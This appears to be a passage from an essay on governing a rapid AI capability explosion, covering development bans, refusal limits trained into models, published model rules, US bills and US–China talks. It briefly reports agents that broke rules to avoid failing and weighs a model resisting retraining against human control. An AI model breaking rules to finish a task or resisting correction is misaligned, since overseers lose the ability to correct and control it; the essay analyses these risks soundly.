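Whether a ten-year delay is worth it depends mostly on how dangerous the fast route is. Alexander points out that waiting leaves people exposed to other disasters that safe superintelligence might prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Christiano's risk estimate for the fastest possible development is close to 50%. If the fast route carries a 50% risk and Plan A carries 15%, the delay improves the overall odds as long as the chance of such a disaster is below about 5% a year. If the fast route carried only a 20% risk, that chance would have to be below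 about 0.6% a year.

### A ban

A ban would stop AI development before expert-level systems existed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) that would control chips and restrict research. Without the research restrictions, better algorithms could keep improving AI on the permitted chips. But research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers.

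Kokotajlo thinks a shutdown might be even better than Plan A at preventing a concentration of power. He prefers Plan A because he doubts that a ban would last, and because a secret project is more dangerous when everyone else has stopped. He might change his mind if he became convinced that agreements could stay stable for decades. Past nuclear agreements provide some support for both views. American and Russian limits on nuclear arms survived for decades before the last treaty expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years after taking effect.

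People might lose less by halting AI progress than it first appears. Kokotajlo expects existing AI to change the economy about as much as the internet did, even if progress stopped today. But people would give up the medical and scientific advances that more capable systems could bring, and this loss would grow every year.

Somebody would also have to decide when to end the ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed term, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has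 taken. Whoever appointed the organisation's members would have great influence over who built superintelligence first, so a ban only postpones the question of control.

### Limits built into the AI

Developers could train the AI to refuse some orders from whoever holds the capability. It could refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately and obey the law even when its owner didn't. Developers also want it to accept shutdown and retraining, so that people can correct mistakes.

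Making a model refuse illegitimate orders can conflict with keeping it under human control. A chief executive might order a model to help rig an election and, when it refuses, tell engineers to retrain it. If the model accepts retraining, its refusal only causes a delay. If it resists, people have lost control of it and could not correct it if it had misunderstood what was legitimate. A model that refuses but accepts retraining is therefore useful mainly when other people can stop the retraining.

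Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI that governments use to obey the law, but this also has gaps. It would help against an official who gave plainly illegal orders, but less against a leader who changed the law first or a company that gained enormous power by legal means.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published rules for their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Claude may object to an order, but it should not lie, sabotage work or escape to avoid correction. When people with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making process has the final say. The constitution covers Anthropic's main public models but doesn't fully fit some of its specialised ones.

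OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value and usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of it. They must also remain subject to human oversight. Users and businesses can therefore direct the model in most matters, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

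Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. These rules address behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents, which broke rules to avoid failing. But "human control" does not specify which human the model should obey when two disagree.

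Of the three, Anthropic's constitution deals most directly with a takeover by the model's own developer. But all three companies can rewrite their rules, and a company could train an internal model on different ones. Publishing the rules makes a change easier to notice only if outsiders can check that training matches them. To protect the public from a developer's leaders, the company would have to give other people, such as independent directors or a regulator, a veto over changes.

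### Where law and diplomacy stand

Chan and colleagues say governments should prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and limit an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. To track automation, companies could report standard measures of it, and independent inspectors could work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. To help steer and limit an explosion, officials could prepare ways to verify agreements with other countries.

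The third priority deals most directly with power. Chan and colleagues want governments to publish information about the AI they use, and to buy AI that helps the branches of government check one another. They also want citizens to have AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses. Inspection under the first priority would help too, but they find that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover automated research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure.

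No US federal law fills this gap yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, three proposals in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) covers a fourth proposal, which would outlaw superintelligence.

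| Measure | Status | What it adds | Effect on who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | A regulator, but no binding federal safety standards | Officials could overrule companies |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Officials would gain more power over releases |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials could see and slow internal work |
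| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | No American company could lawfully build it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Outsiders would learn more |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours | Outsiders would learn more |
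| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Outsiders could check companies' claims |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address an intelligence explosion inside a company, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, slightly longer than the whole explosion lasts in the worked example. All three regulatory bills would move power from companies to the executive branch. That would make a takeover by a company's chief executive harder, but it would protect against one by a president only if Congress and the courts can supervise the regulator. The administration already influences AI releases without such a law, under rules it keeps secret.

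The state laws mainly concern safety, though whistleblowers and auditors could also expose an attempt to gain power. Their penalties are modest. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with revenue above $500 million and that a first violation costs up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of any covered developer's revenue.

Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and outside checks would make it harder to accumulate power secretly, but the outline does not limit how much AI one government or company may control.

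In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China said AI should be "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

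These talks could lead to the inspections that Plan A needs, and an incident channel might stop a false alarm from becoming a war. So far the talks concern safety and the risk of conflict. An army of AI systems that obeyed a single president would be under human control, and neither government has proposed limiting such an army.
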